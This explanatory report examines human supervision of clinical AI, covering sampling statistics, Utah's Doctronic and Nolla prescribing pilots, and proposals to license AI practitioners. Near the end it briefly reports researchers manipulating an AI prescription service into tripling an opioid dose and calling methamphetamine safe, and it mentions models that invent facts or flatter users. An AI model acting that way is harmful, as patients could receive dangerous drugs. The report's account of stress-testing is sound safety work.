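Supervisors may also become less able to do the job themselves. Sánchez found only one study that tested this directly, in four Polish endoscopy centres that had started using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

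The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A change in the patients is more plausible, because the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random. The study also can't show whether the effect lasts.

If the effect is real, supervision could weaken itself over time. Kantor suggests that medicine may now be at "peak oversight", because today's clinicians learned their skills before AI was widespread and their successors may not. A hospital could guard against this by having supervisors handle some cases without AI and testing their results. Sánchez recommends studying such tests as a safety measure.

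### What a sample can find

Sampled review saves the most time, and it is the usual next step once a service stops checking everything. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and clinicians review 100 of them at random. If e is the error rate, s the share of errors that reviewers notice and n the number of decisions they review, the chance that they find at least one error is

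1 − (1 − s × e)^n

| Errors that reviewers notice | Chance of finding at least one error in 100 reviews | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 299 |
| 70% | 50% | 427 |
| 39%, as in the breast-screening experiment | 32% | 767 |

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, about ten of them wrong, and reviewers check a random sample of 100. If they notice 70% of the errors in the sample, they will find fewer than one on average, and the others will affect patients without anyone knowing. A sample with no errors is therefore weak evidence that the system makes none. If a catastrophic error happens once in 10,000 decisions, a sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of including one. A clinic can improve these odds by reviewing every prescription for a blood thinner and only a few of those for acne cream.

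Companies often report an agreement rate, the share of AI decisions that reviewing clinicians endorse. A rate of 99% can mean that the AI is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers notice every error, or that it is wrong 5% of the time and they notice only one error in five. To tell these two cases apart, a clinic has to measure how many errors its reviewers notice, for example by mixing decisions it knows to be wrong into the ones they check.

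### When the system is better than its supervisor

People and AI can do better together than people alone. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women described by Sánchez, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan. It also cut the reading workload by 44% without increasing the number of cancers that surfaced between screenings. But no group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed.

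The AMIE simulation comes closer to isolating the supervisor's contribution. AMIE interviewed actors in 60 scenarios, then drafted a medical note and a message to the patient. An experienced physician edited both and decided whether to send the message. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as AMIE under the same supervision. Independent physicians gave the overall result good ratings in 68% of AMIE's cases, 35% of the early-career physicians' cases and 43% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases.

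Supervised AI did better than supervised clinicians, but not because of the supervisors' edits. The edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Supervisors helped the early-career physicians more, improving their initially weaker diagnoses in 12 scenarios.

This supports the view that supervision adds little once a system outperforms its supervisors. So does the written-case trial in which ChatGPT alone scored far higher than physicians who used it. Both experiments used models that are now old, so the gap between AI and physicians could be larger today. If so, requiring a physician's approval would delay care and sometimes make a good answer worse, but the physician's signature would still reassure people.

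These results warrant caution because Google researchers ran the AMIE simulation and the clinicians were working under unfamiliar rules. Many edits only shortened AMIE's long notes, which raters may have marked down, and the supervisors did consistently correct its false statements. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which help from GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, so how people and software work together may matter as much as which is better.

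Those who consider supervision indispensable can also argue that average accuracy is the wrong measure. A supervisor who is worse overall can still be useful if they make different mistakes from the system. Let f be the share of correct AI decisions that the supervisor changes to wrong ones. The error rate after supervision is then

e × (1 − s) + (1 − e) × f

Suppose the supervisor corrects 70% of the AI's errors and spoils 2% of its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, supervision reduces the error rate to 4.8%. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, supervision raises the error rate to about 2.3%, because the supervisor corrects seven errors per 1,000 decisions and introduces about 20. Supervision is still worthwhile if the corrected errors do, on average, about three times as much harm as the new ones. For example, catching seven missed brain bleeds far outweighs causing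 20 unnecessary appointments.

A service with a very accurate system could let any supervisor add an urgent examination or block a dangerous drug, but require a second clinician to agree before anyone cancels an examination the system recommended. This would keep most of the protection that supervisors provide and prevent some of the harm from mistaken cancellations.

Even good supervisors will miss some kinds of failure if they only check individual decisions. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. The clinicians who received the alerts saw one patient at a time and could not count the cases the program missed.

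## Reducing supervision in stages: the Utah pilots

If a clinician has to check every decision an AI system makes, the system does little to relieve a shortage of clinicians. Developers therefore want supervision to shrink as a system builds a good record. In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to try this with prescription renewals. In its prescribing pilots, clinicians first approve decisions before they take effect, then review every decision afterward, and finally review only a sample. Each reduction depends on the results of the previous stage, so the strength of that evidence matters.

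### What the state waives

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that temporarily waives certain rules so that companies can try products under supervision. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign any waiver. In medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The first term lasts up to 12 months, and the office may grant two 12-month extensions.

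Doctronic, which offers AI health advice and video visits with physicians, signed its agreement in October 2025. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the division will not treat the company's AI as practising without a licence when it renews a prescription. The AI is also exempt from some duties of telehealth providers, such as keeping medical records that patients can obtain.

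The agreement also protects the physicians named on the AI's renewals. The division will not discipline them for relying on the AI if they only served as the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue. The office assures the public that every order has an "accountable practitioner," but the state has agreed not to discipline that practitioner for serving in this role.

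Federal law still applies. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the FDA declined to comment when the pilot began and called the matter outside its purview.

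The agreement states that it is not an endorsement, and Doctronic may not mention it in advertising without the office's written approval. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's Department of Commerce, told reporters "We're not promoting this product", according to FOX 13's *Utah launches state-approved AI program to handle prescription refills*. But her department's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called the pilot a "state-approved program" and quoted both of Doctronic's founders on its benefits, so a patient who read it could easily have taken it for an endorsement.

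### How Doctronic renews a prescription

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. The patient then answers the software's questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they do not, or if the information conflicts, it sends the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

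The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Its list of about 190 drugs leaves out injectables and short courses of antibiotics, but the drugs on it still vary widely in risk. They include vitamin D and hay fever tablets, as well as apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding.

In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals itself and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the third, physicians review 5–10% each month. The original agreement set the first phase at 250 patients and the second at the next 1,000. It lists what Doctronic must measure, including the agreement rate, but gives no passing score, so the office must judge whether to move to the next phase.

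The state has since changed the rule for leaving the first phase. Each group of medicines now leaves the phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement, because a good record with hay fever tablets no longer helps release blood thinners from review. But a drug that makes up 1% of its group's renewals would appear only two or three times in 250. The rule also now counts prescriptions instead of patients, so someone who renews three medicines in the same group counts three times.

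Doctronic's application offered little evidence about renewals. It cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by both founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint differs from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner for another three months. One founder, Adam Oskowitz, nevertheless told Politico that the AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor". Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted in March that pre-launch evidence was limited and that nobody had planned an independent evaluation.

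### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the data sheet's main percentages, which would give the following results per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Physician's opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | Renewal appropriate (91%) | 655 |
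| Renew | More information needed, such as laboratory results (9%) | 65 |
| Escalate to a physician (28%) | Escalation appropriate (69%) | 193 |
| Escalate to a physician | Overly cautious (31%) | 87 |

The first physician to review each renewal agreed with the AI in 91% of cases. When that physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case, and at least one of the two agreed with the AI in 97% of all cases. Some accounts report 97% instead of 91%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that both figures come from the data sheet.

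The higher figure is a more lenient measure because a second opinion could only raise it. There is no report of a second physician reviewing the renewals that the first had approved. If two physicians each objected to 9% of renewals at random, at least one would approve 99% of them, but both would approve only 83%. The 91% figure therefore better summarizes how a single reviewer responded. If escalations are included, physicians agreed with about 85% of all the AI's decisions, although most of the additional disagreement was about the AI being too cautious, which is the safer kind of mistake.

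Press accounts give these percentages without the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The number of cases affects how precise the percentages are. If the AI had handled 250 requests and recommended renewal in 180, an agreement rate of 91% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%. With 50 recommendations, the interval would be about 80% to 96%.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. They may have been scrupulous, but their employer needed a high agreement rate to reach the next phase. The state has since started an independent review. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison is sensible because physicians often differ about whether a patient needs another blood test before a renewal, but the result is less reassuring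 if both physicians worked only from information the AI had collected.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic graded the disagreements between its AI and its physicians and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside security test found potential weaknesses under hostile use, but the office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

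The lack of serious incidents is evidence about the AI and its supervisors together. If the AI recommended a dangerous renewal in the first phase and a physician stopped it, no incident would follow. The graded disagreements are better evidence of what would happen without the physician, provided someone other than the company checks the grades.

### The dispute over suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that renewals are more than routine paperwork, because physicians use them to adjust doses, look for side effects and check that a drug still works. Patients who miss these checks, they said, may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

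The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the two agencies that had signed the agreement replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI had to ask about the matters the board listed, and that the board's role was advisory.

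The state's answer was a reasonable response to the claim that patients were in danger in April, but it did not address the later phases. It relied on a review that the first phase is meant to justify ending. The board also had good reason to complain about the process. Doctronic's proposal described the pilot as an opportunity for the state medical board to learn and promised to share the results with the board. Yet the board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that members had first heard of the pilot from the news.

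The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to the board's chair that AI should "complement, not supplant" clinicians' judgement. Applied strictly, that principle would rule out renewals without prior approval, however well the AI performed. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued that a renewal often requires individual judgement about whether the patient's condition has changed or laboratory work is overdue.

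Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that AI could prescribe, but objects that Utah has in effect given an AI a medical licence without the years of standardised testing and training required of doctors. This objection is more useful to a regulator than a rule that clinicians must always decide, because evidence could satisfy it. It also applies to the pilot's main weakness, which is that Doctronic began treating patients before anyone outside the company had examined its performance on renewals.

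The state's best defence of the pilot compares the AI with ordinary practice. In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) noted that physicians often work through renewal requests in a queue, with limited review of recent tests. Utah's pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. About 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and researchers have linked missed medication to roughly 125,000 American deaths a year. A cautious AI that asks every patient about side effects could be better than a physician's hurried approval. But the office conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

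The memorandum considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain patients' medical records. The strictest option would have required patients to let the company retrieve their records or accept a free telehealth appointment. The office rejected this as too great a barrier and recommended that Doctronic offer both but let patients refuse. The office was worried about people without a regular doctor, but they could have taken the free appointment. The strict rule would have excluded only people who refused the appointment and whose records the company could not retrieve.

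The office also reasoned that the list of drugs already left out those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum it proposed that patients on apixaban or rivaroxaban have current laboratory results on file, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These proposals are sensible, and they show the original list was less cautious than the office had assumed.

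The dispute led to changes. The state removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from the pilot, and it proposed extra questions and physician visits for patients on blood thinners and steroids. It asked Doctronic to drop a clause disclaiming liability for malpractice. The office and the medical board set up a joint working group, and outside evaluators began checking the company's data. The state's advisory group now includes Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who had publicly criticised the pilot.

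### Acne creams and the other October pilots

In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots and framework agreements with its two largest health systems. An executive at one of those systems, Intermountain Health, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the three pilots could eventually deliver medicines and care plans without human review.

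Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's in one respect, because its AI chooses a treatment that no clinician has already prescribed for the patient. The app scores acne severity from photographs taken at five angles, combines the score with the patient's medical history and selects one of eight creams or gels. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Zach Boyd, the director of the AI office, told KPCW that he considers acne a suitable place to start because it is common and relatively low-risk.

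| | Doctronic, original agreement | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews about 190 existing medicines | Starts and renews eight topical acne medicines |
| Prior approval | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Full retrospective review | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 to 500 patients |
| Sampled review | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Condition for moving on | No passing score | 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |

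Accounts differ on how many patients Nolla's second stage covers. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives 400, while Nolla's medical adviser told KSL it would be about 500. The adviser may have meant the total for the first two stages.

Nolla's app must not prescribe if there is a hard stop, such as pregnancy. In the first stage, two physicians review each prescription, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). A serious adverse event returns the service to full prior review. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. These changes corrected several faults of the Doctronic agreement, but the state also shortened the first stage.

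August AI will renew prescriptions for stable adults, as Doctronic does. It plans to start with lower-risk drugs from a list of about 148, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Expect Fitness will use AI to assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists will review the plans in the first phase. Both companies need regulators' written approval before reducing supervision.

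John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that AI practising alone can meet the high standards that apply to human clinicians. Nolla can reply that the most likely side effects of its creams are redness, dryness and peeling, and that pharmacies sell some of the drugs without a prescription. Most of the reassurance here comes from what doctors already know about the drugs, and a pilot with 100 patients could not have provided it.

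### What a clean record proves

As with a run of error-free test cases, a stage without a serious adverse event sets only an upper limit on the true rate. For n patients, this formula gives the limit, p, at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Patients without a serious event | Highest plausible rate | Events per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 300 |
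| 250 (Doctronic's original first phase) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's original first two phases) | 0.24% | 24 |

The true rates may be far lower, but a company that treats 100 patients without a serious event has not ruled out a rate of one in 34. A regulator can use the same formula to decide how long a stage should be. If it would accept one serious event per 1,000 patients, it needs about 3,000 patients without one. Blood thinners may justify a stage that long, but acne creams probably do not.

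The calculation assumes that the company hears about every event. If patients report only half of them, 500 patients without a reported event are compatible with a true rate of about 1.2%. Patients may not report a problem because they do not connect it with the renewal. Someone who faints because a blood pressure dose has become too strong may go to an emergency department and not think to tell Doctronic.

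As in Doctronic's first phase, a clean record in Nolla's first stage could be partly due to the physicians who approve each prescription. The second stage will provide the first direct evidence about prescriptions the app issues alone. If that stage has 400 patients and none has a serious event, the upper limit on the rate of serious events is about 0.75%.

The requirement of no missed hard stops is strict, but a stage with few patients tests it poorly. If ten of the first 100 patients have a reason not to receive the drug and the app catches all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of such patients in the long run. The reviewing physicians will also miss some of these reasons. For example, a patient who does not yet know she is pregnant will give them the same answer she gave the app.

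Nolla's adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. A test that large could be much stronger evidence than 100 patients for scoring acne from photographs, depending on who chose the cases and decided the correct answers. It would show little about whether real patients disclose a pregnancy or use the cream as directed.

### Agreement and correctness

Nolla's 95% threshold is also an imprecise test. If reviewers agree with 95 of the app's first 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 89% to 98%. An app with a true rate of 92% would reach 95 out of 100 about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 97% would fall short about 8% of the time.

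A pilot's result can depend on how the company counts. Doctronic's pilot had no threshold, but under Nolla's threshold its 91% figure would have failed and its 97% figure would have passed. Having two reviewers creates the same problem for Nolla. If each physician rejects four of the 100 prescriptions, and they reject different ones, each agrees with the app 96% of the time, both agree with it 92% of the time, and at least one agrees with it every time. The state should therefore set the counting rule before the first patient enrols.

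Even a precise agreement rate would not measure correctness. A reviewer can reject a sound prescription, or approve a bad one because the patient's answers left out an important fact. Suppose a man taking apixaban forgets to mention that he has started taking over-the-counter ibuprofen every day, which raises his risk of bleeding. The pharmacy database may not show the ibuprofen. The AI recommends a renewal, the physician reads the same answers and approves it, and the case counts as an agreement.

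A high agreement rate can also reflect easy cases. If one standard cream suits 95% of the adults who qualify for Nolla's service, a program that prescribed it to everybody would reach the threshold without examining any photographs. The state could check for this by comparing Nolla's score with that program's. It could also report agreement separately for the patients who need a different treatment.

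A single disagreement rate also gives every disagreement equal weight. Five disagreements about the strength of a gel count the same as five about whether a rash is acne. Utah's rule on hard stops and Doctronic's grading of disagreements by risk partly correct for this. A regulator could go further and set a separate limit for disagreements that might have led to serious harm.

Outside evaluators can supply some of the missing evidence. Utah wants auditing firms and academic organisations to review decision logs with patients' identities removed, and to stress-test the safeguards. This should expose inflated agreement rates, but the logs cannot include a drug that the patient never mentioned. To find such omissions, evaluators would need to interview a random sample of patients and compare the answers with recent blood tests and records from other clinics.

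## Licensing AI as a practitioner

Utah can waive its rules for a company for three years at most. A company that wants its AI to keep treating patients after that will need longer-lasting permission, which some scholars and legislators think should be a licence like those doctors and nurses hold. Shortly before Utah's first pilot began, *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025) described what such a licence would require.

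### Why device review suits narrow tools

*From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises three assumptions behind device review: the FDA reviews a fixed algorithm once, a label can describe its use, and a single manufacturer controls the product. A program that classifies lung lesions fits all three, but a general model that reads scans, doses drugs and counsels patients fits none. Its owner changes it often, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. One company may have built it, a second adapted it and a third added a plug-in.

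A licence would help with some of these problems. A licensing board could add functions one at a time as evidence arrived, which is easier than writing a single label for everything. A licence would help less with updates than it seems to, because the FDA can already approve a plan for future changes, as it did for UpDoc. Nor would it settle which of the three companies is responsible, because the board would still have to decide which of them should hold the licence.

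### Examinations, residency and scope

Suppose the telehealth company applied for the licence that Bressman and colleagues propose. Its assistant would first take "AI national board examinations", which test competencies the board has set in advance. It would then enter a "residency", a supervised pilot in a health system nationally accredited to run one. If it did well, the board would grant a licence that specified its scope of practice, meaning which functions it may perform, for which patients, and how closely a clinician must supervise each one.

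Each hospital would then decide what the assistant may do there, much as hospitals now authorise individual surgeons to perform particular operations. A hospital's AI committee might let the assistant interpret urine tests but not prescribe, and could switch it off if local results were poor. Every year the developer would run updated tests and report clinical results to the board. The board would also hear complaints. It could put the assistant on probation, require a software patch, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it would publish a database of disciplined models.

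Under the proposal, a new federal licensing board would ideally do this work, according to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. The FDA could keep its role in assessing systems before release, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline. The proposal's precedent is the physician assistant or nurse practitioner, who often works under a physician's supervision.

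Trang (2025), in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, reports that the developer would get its licence for the base model. This is a weakness, because what a company adds to a model can make the finished product less safe. Hospital committees would catch some of the resulting faults, but a two-doctor practice has no such committee. A licence that named the finished product and its version would be safer.

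Other scholars have proposed similar schemes. David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel, both former federal health officials, argued in 2024 that regulators might treat clinical generative AI more like a clinician than a device. In 2025 Freyer and colleagues suggested that AI agents should gain autonomy in steps, as doctors do in training.

### A federal office that developers would fund

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) addresses agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. It proposes that Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the health department. Developers would pay for the office through fees, as they do at the FDA.

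Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. The AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three steps of the national medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialty examination. It would then see a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence might let the AI take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would expire after a year or two unless the office renewed it.

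Bressman (2026) has less faith in such examinations. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* calls a board-style exam "no longer a meaningful benchmark" because a model can excel at test questions and still invent facts, flatter the user or behave unpredictably in practice. A simple calculation supports this view. Suppose a regulator thinks a system has a 50% chance of being safe, and that 99% of safe systems and 95% of unsafe ones would pass the exam. A pass raises the chance to only 51%. If a residency passes 90% of safe systems and 15% of unsafe ones, completing it instead raises the chance from 50% to about 86%. The figures are invented, but any exam that nearly every candidate passes will barely change the estimate, so most of the evidence of safety has to come from the residency.

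Developers could afford to have physicians review an AI's cases during a residency. Suppose a residency for one function covers 3,000 patients, enough to test a limit of one serious event per 1,000. If a physician spends 12 minutes reviewing each case and costs $150 an hour, the reviews take 600 hours and cost $90,000. Reviews for 50 functions, each with its own residency, would cost $4.5 million, much less than many clinical trials.

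Under Bergman's plan, federal certification would bind the states, but they would still control scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that AI health companies are lobbying for a single national pathway because they say state-by-state approval slows innovation. Bergman's plan would give these companies a single examination, but a state could still forbid a certified system from prescribing.

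### Bills in Congress and the states

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI prescribe medicines without human sign-off. The AI would need both a state's authorisation and the FDA's clearance or approval, so a company could not choose the easier regulator. The bill creates no examination or residency of its own. It had not left committee when Bressman wrote in April 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

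The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures. The institute is a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. The bill would create a new kind of health care provider, a company licensed by the state to deliver care through AI. Under the highest grade of licence, the company's AI could diagnose patients on its own and prescribe drugs other than controlled substances. A new licensee would practise provisionally for two years, or less if it proved itself sooner, and would receive a full licence once its performance met or exceeded human benchmarks. Licensees' fees are meant to cover the cost of the scheme, with a temporary state subsidy at the start.

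The bill would also shift the burden of proof to the official in charge. Before adopting a general rule that materially restricts what AI providers may do, the official would have to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and show that no milder rule would address it. Two-thirds of an advisory board would also have to agree. The board has nine members, so any four could block such a rule. Four seats go to people with expertise in fields such as technology or health administration, who need no clinical licence, and the governor can dismiss any member at will.

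The same requirement covers any "benchmark" that creates a new barrier to entry. A regulator who wanted a harder safety test might therefore need substantial evidence of the danger the test was meant to detect. An earlier version, the Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act*, makes this principle explicit by treating AI services as "presumed authorized unless a specific, data-backed safety risk is identified". A lack of evidence keeps a product off the market under device law, but would prevent restrictions under this presumption.

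During the provisional period, the official could still cap an individual company's patient numbers or require physicians to review its cases. But limits on numbers and location would not apply to consenting patients who were referred by a physician and either had several chronic illnesses or lived where doctors are scarce. This exception would help people with the greatest need, but it would also let the sickest patients use a new system in unlimited numbers before anyone knew how well it worked.

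If the official did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence for up to 90 days after swearing that it met the insurance, safety and other requirements. A deadline is a reasonable defence against officials who never answer, but the applicant's sworn statement is poor evidence that its product is safe.

The institute argues that patients will use AI whatever legislatures do, so the state should bring it inside the health system, where someone is accountable. It also fears that existing professions will use licensing to keep out competitors, as happened when a North Carolina dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. The US Supreme Court ruled against the board in 2015. But the bill protects AI companies even from restrictions intended for safety. A ban on rules that serve only to protect incumbents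 would meet the institute's concern about competition without requiring six votes for every safeguard.

Versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports that in Iowa a lobbyist for the institute was the only speaker in favour, while a physicians' group wanted a trained human to serve as a safety check. The two-thirds clause also appears in the *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft that the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of state legislators, posted for its members to debate.

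New York lawmakers introduced a bill in spring 2026 that takes the opposite approach. It treats clinical AI like a person practising medicine without a licence and could make it illegal for AI to give even basic medical guidance, according to Hashem Zikry, who argues against it in the Los Angeles Times. The bill's supporters can say that the law already forbids unlicensed people from giving such advice, however well informed they are. But a ban that broad would stop a chatbot from telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, and it would leave no way to approve a good system.

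### Who has authority over an AI that practises

An AI that examines and treats patients resembles both a product and a practitioner, so the FDA and the states can each claim authority to regulate it. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) advises telehealth companies to consider federal device rules alongside state law.

Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, and worry that regulators will interfere with each other, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The doubt is understandable, since the FDA's proposed competency tests look much like a licensing exam. The Cicero Institute goes further and wants states to declare autonomous clinical AI a professional service instead of a device. It compares such services to tests that laboratories develop for their own use. In March 2025, a federal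 court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that would have regulated those tests as devices.

The comparison is weak, because the 2016 exemption for clinical software does not cover a program just because it is very capable. Bressman concludes from the FDA's own guidance that Doctronic's renewal software is a device. The earlier Cicero bill, by its own terms, authorises nothing that federal law expressly prohibits. A company could therefore hold a valid state licence and still be breaking federal device law. The FDA has not commented publicly on the Utah pilot, so that question remains open.

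Authority is also in dispute within states. In Utah, members of the medical board said Doctronic's pilot amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The Cicero bill would end such disputes by barring every other licensing board from restricting the use of licensed AI services. That would make it clear who has authority, but it would also leave the boards that know most about medicine without a say.

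### How far the comparison with doctors holds

Medical licensing examiners assume that young doctors have ordinary judgement, and do not check whether they would notice that an adult patient cannot weigh seven kilograms. An AI might answer a hard question about heart failure correctly and then calculate a dose from that weight. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist, calls this unevenness a "fragile frontier" and wants tests designed for AI instead of adapted board questions. Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026) reproduces the Medscape article that contains his views.

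Supporters of a licence can answer that examiners are free to test an AI for whatever they take for granted in people. Software can work through 10,000 cases overnight, so a board could know far more about an AI than it has ever known about a physician. This is a good answer for weaknesses that examiners can imagine, but the others have to be found during the residency.

Examiners also assume that a patient cannot reprogram the doctor. Zikry reports that in early 2026 researchers manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose and labelling methamphetamine as safe. A licensing test for AI would need a section in which experts try to make the system misbehave, which the examination for doctors does not have.

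Copies of one model also share the same gaps in knowledge, so one gap can affect all their patients. Suppose 10,000 patients take two drugs that are dangerous together, and 2% of physicians do not know about the danger. About 200 patients will get bad advice, and many of them will have a pharmacist or another doctor who knows better. If a single AI advises all 10,000 and has a 2% chance of the same gap, the average number who get bad advice is still 200, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000. A licensing board used to disciplining one doctor at a time has no experience with a failure on that scale.

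Errors are also easier to correct when every copy of a system is the same. The developer can fix an error in all the copies, whereas a medical board has no equivalent way to correct every physician in the state. Suspending the licence would also stop all the copies at once, which could leave a rural clinic with nobody to see its patients. A board should therefore require a plan for replacement care before it lets a clinic depend on one system.

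Doctors change slowly, so checking them every few years makes sense, but annual retesting is too rare for a model that its developer updates every month. If the board retests the model each January, 11 of the year's 12 versions will be used on patients without a board test. The board could instead license a fixed version and require the developer to rerun the tests before each update. The Cicero bill requires companies to keep a record of each version for two years, but its August 2026 text exempts components that the company cannot access, such as another firm's language model, which are the most likely to change without warning.

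In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Southwick (2026) reports that Emanuel, one of Bergman's co-authors, expects that as AI becomes more accurate, requiring a human in the loop may make it perform worse. Bergman adds that the number of clinicians limits how far AI that assists them can extend care, so only autonomous systems can close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians. Both are good reasons to create some route to independent practice for AI, but they do not show that it should copy the route for doctors.

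### What the profession would accept

In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, the editorial that accompanied Bressman's proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called it "a clever thought experiment". They welcomed its flexibility but thought that a central regulator would still have to assess each model's potential for harm before use. They also doubted that a licensing body with enough expertise in medical AI would be easy to build, and considered liability a "thorny question". The proposal meets the first concern by keeping the FDA's assessment. The concern about expertise is harder to meet, because a board would need people who understand both medicine and machine learning, and AI companies compete for them.

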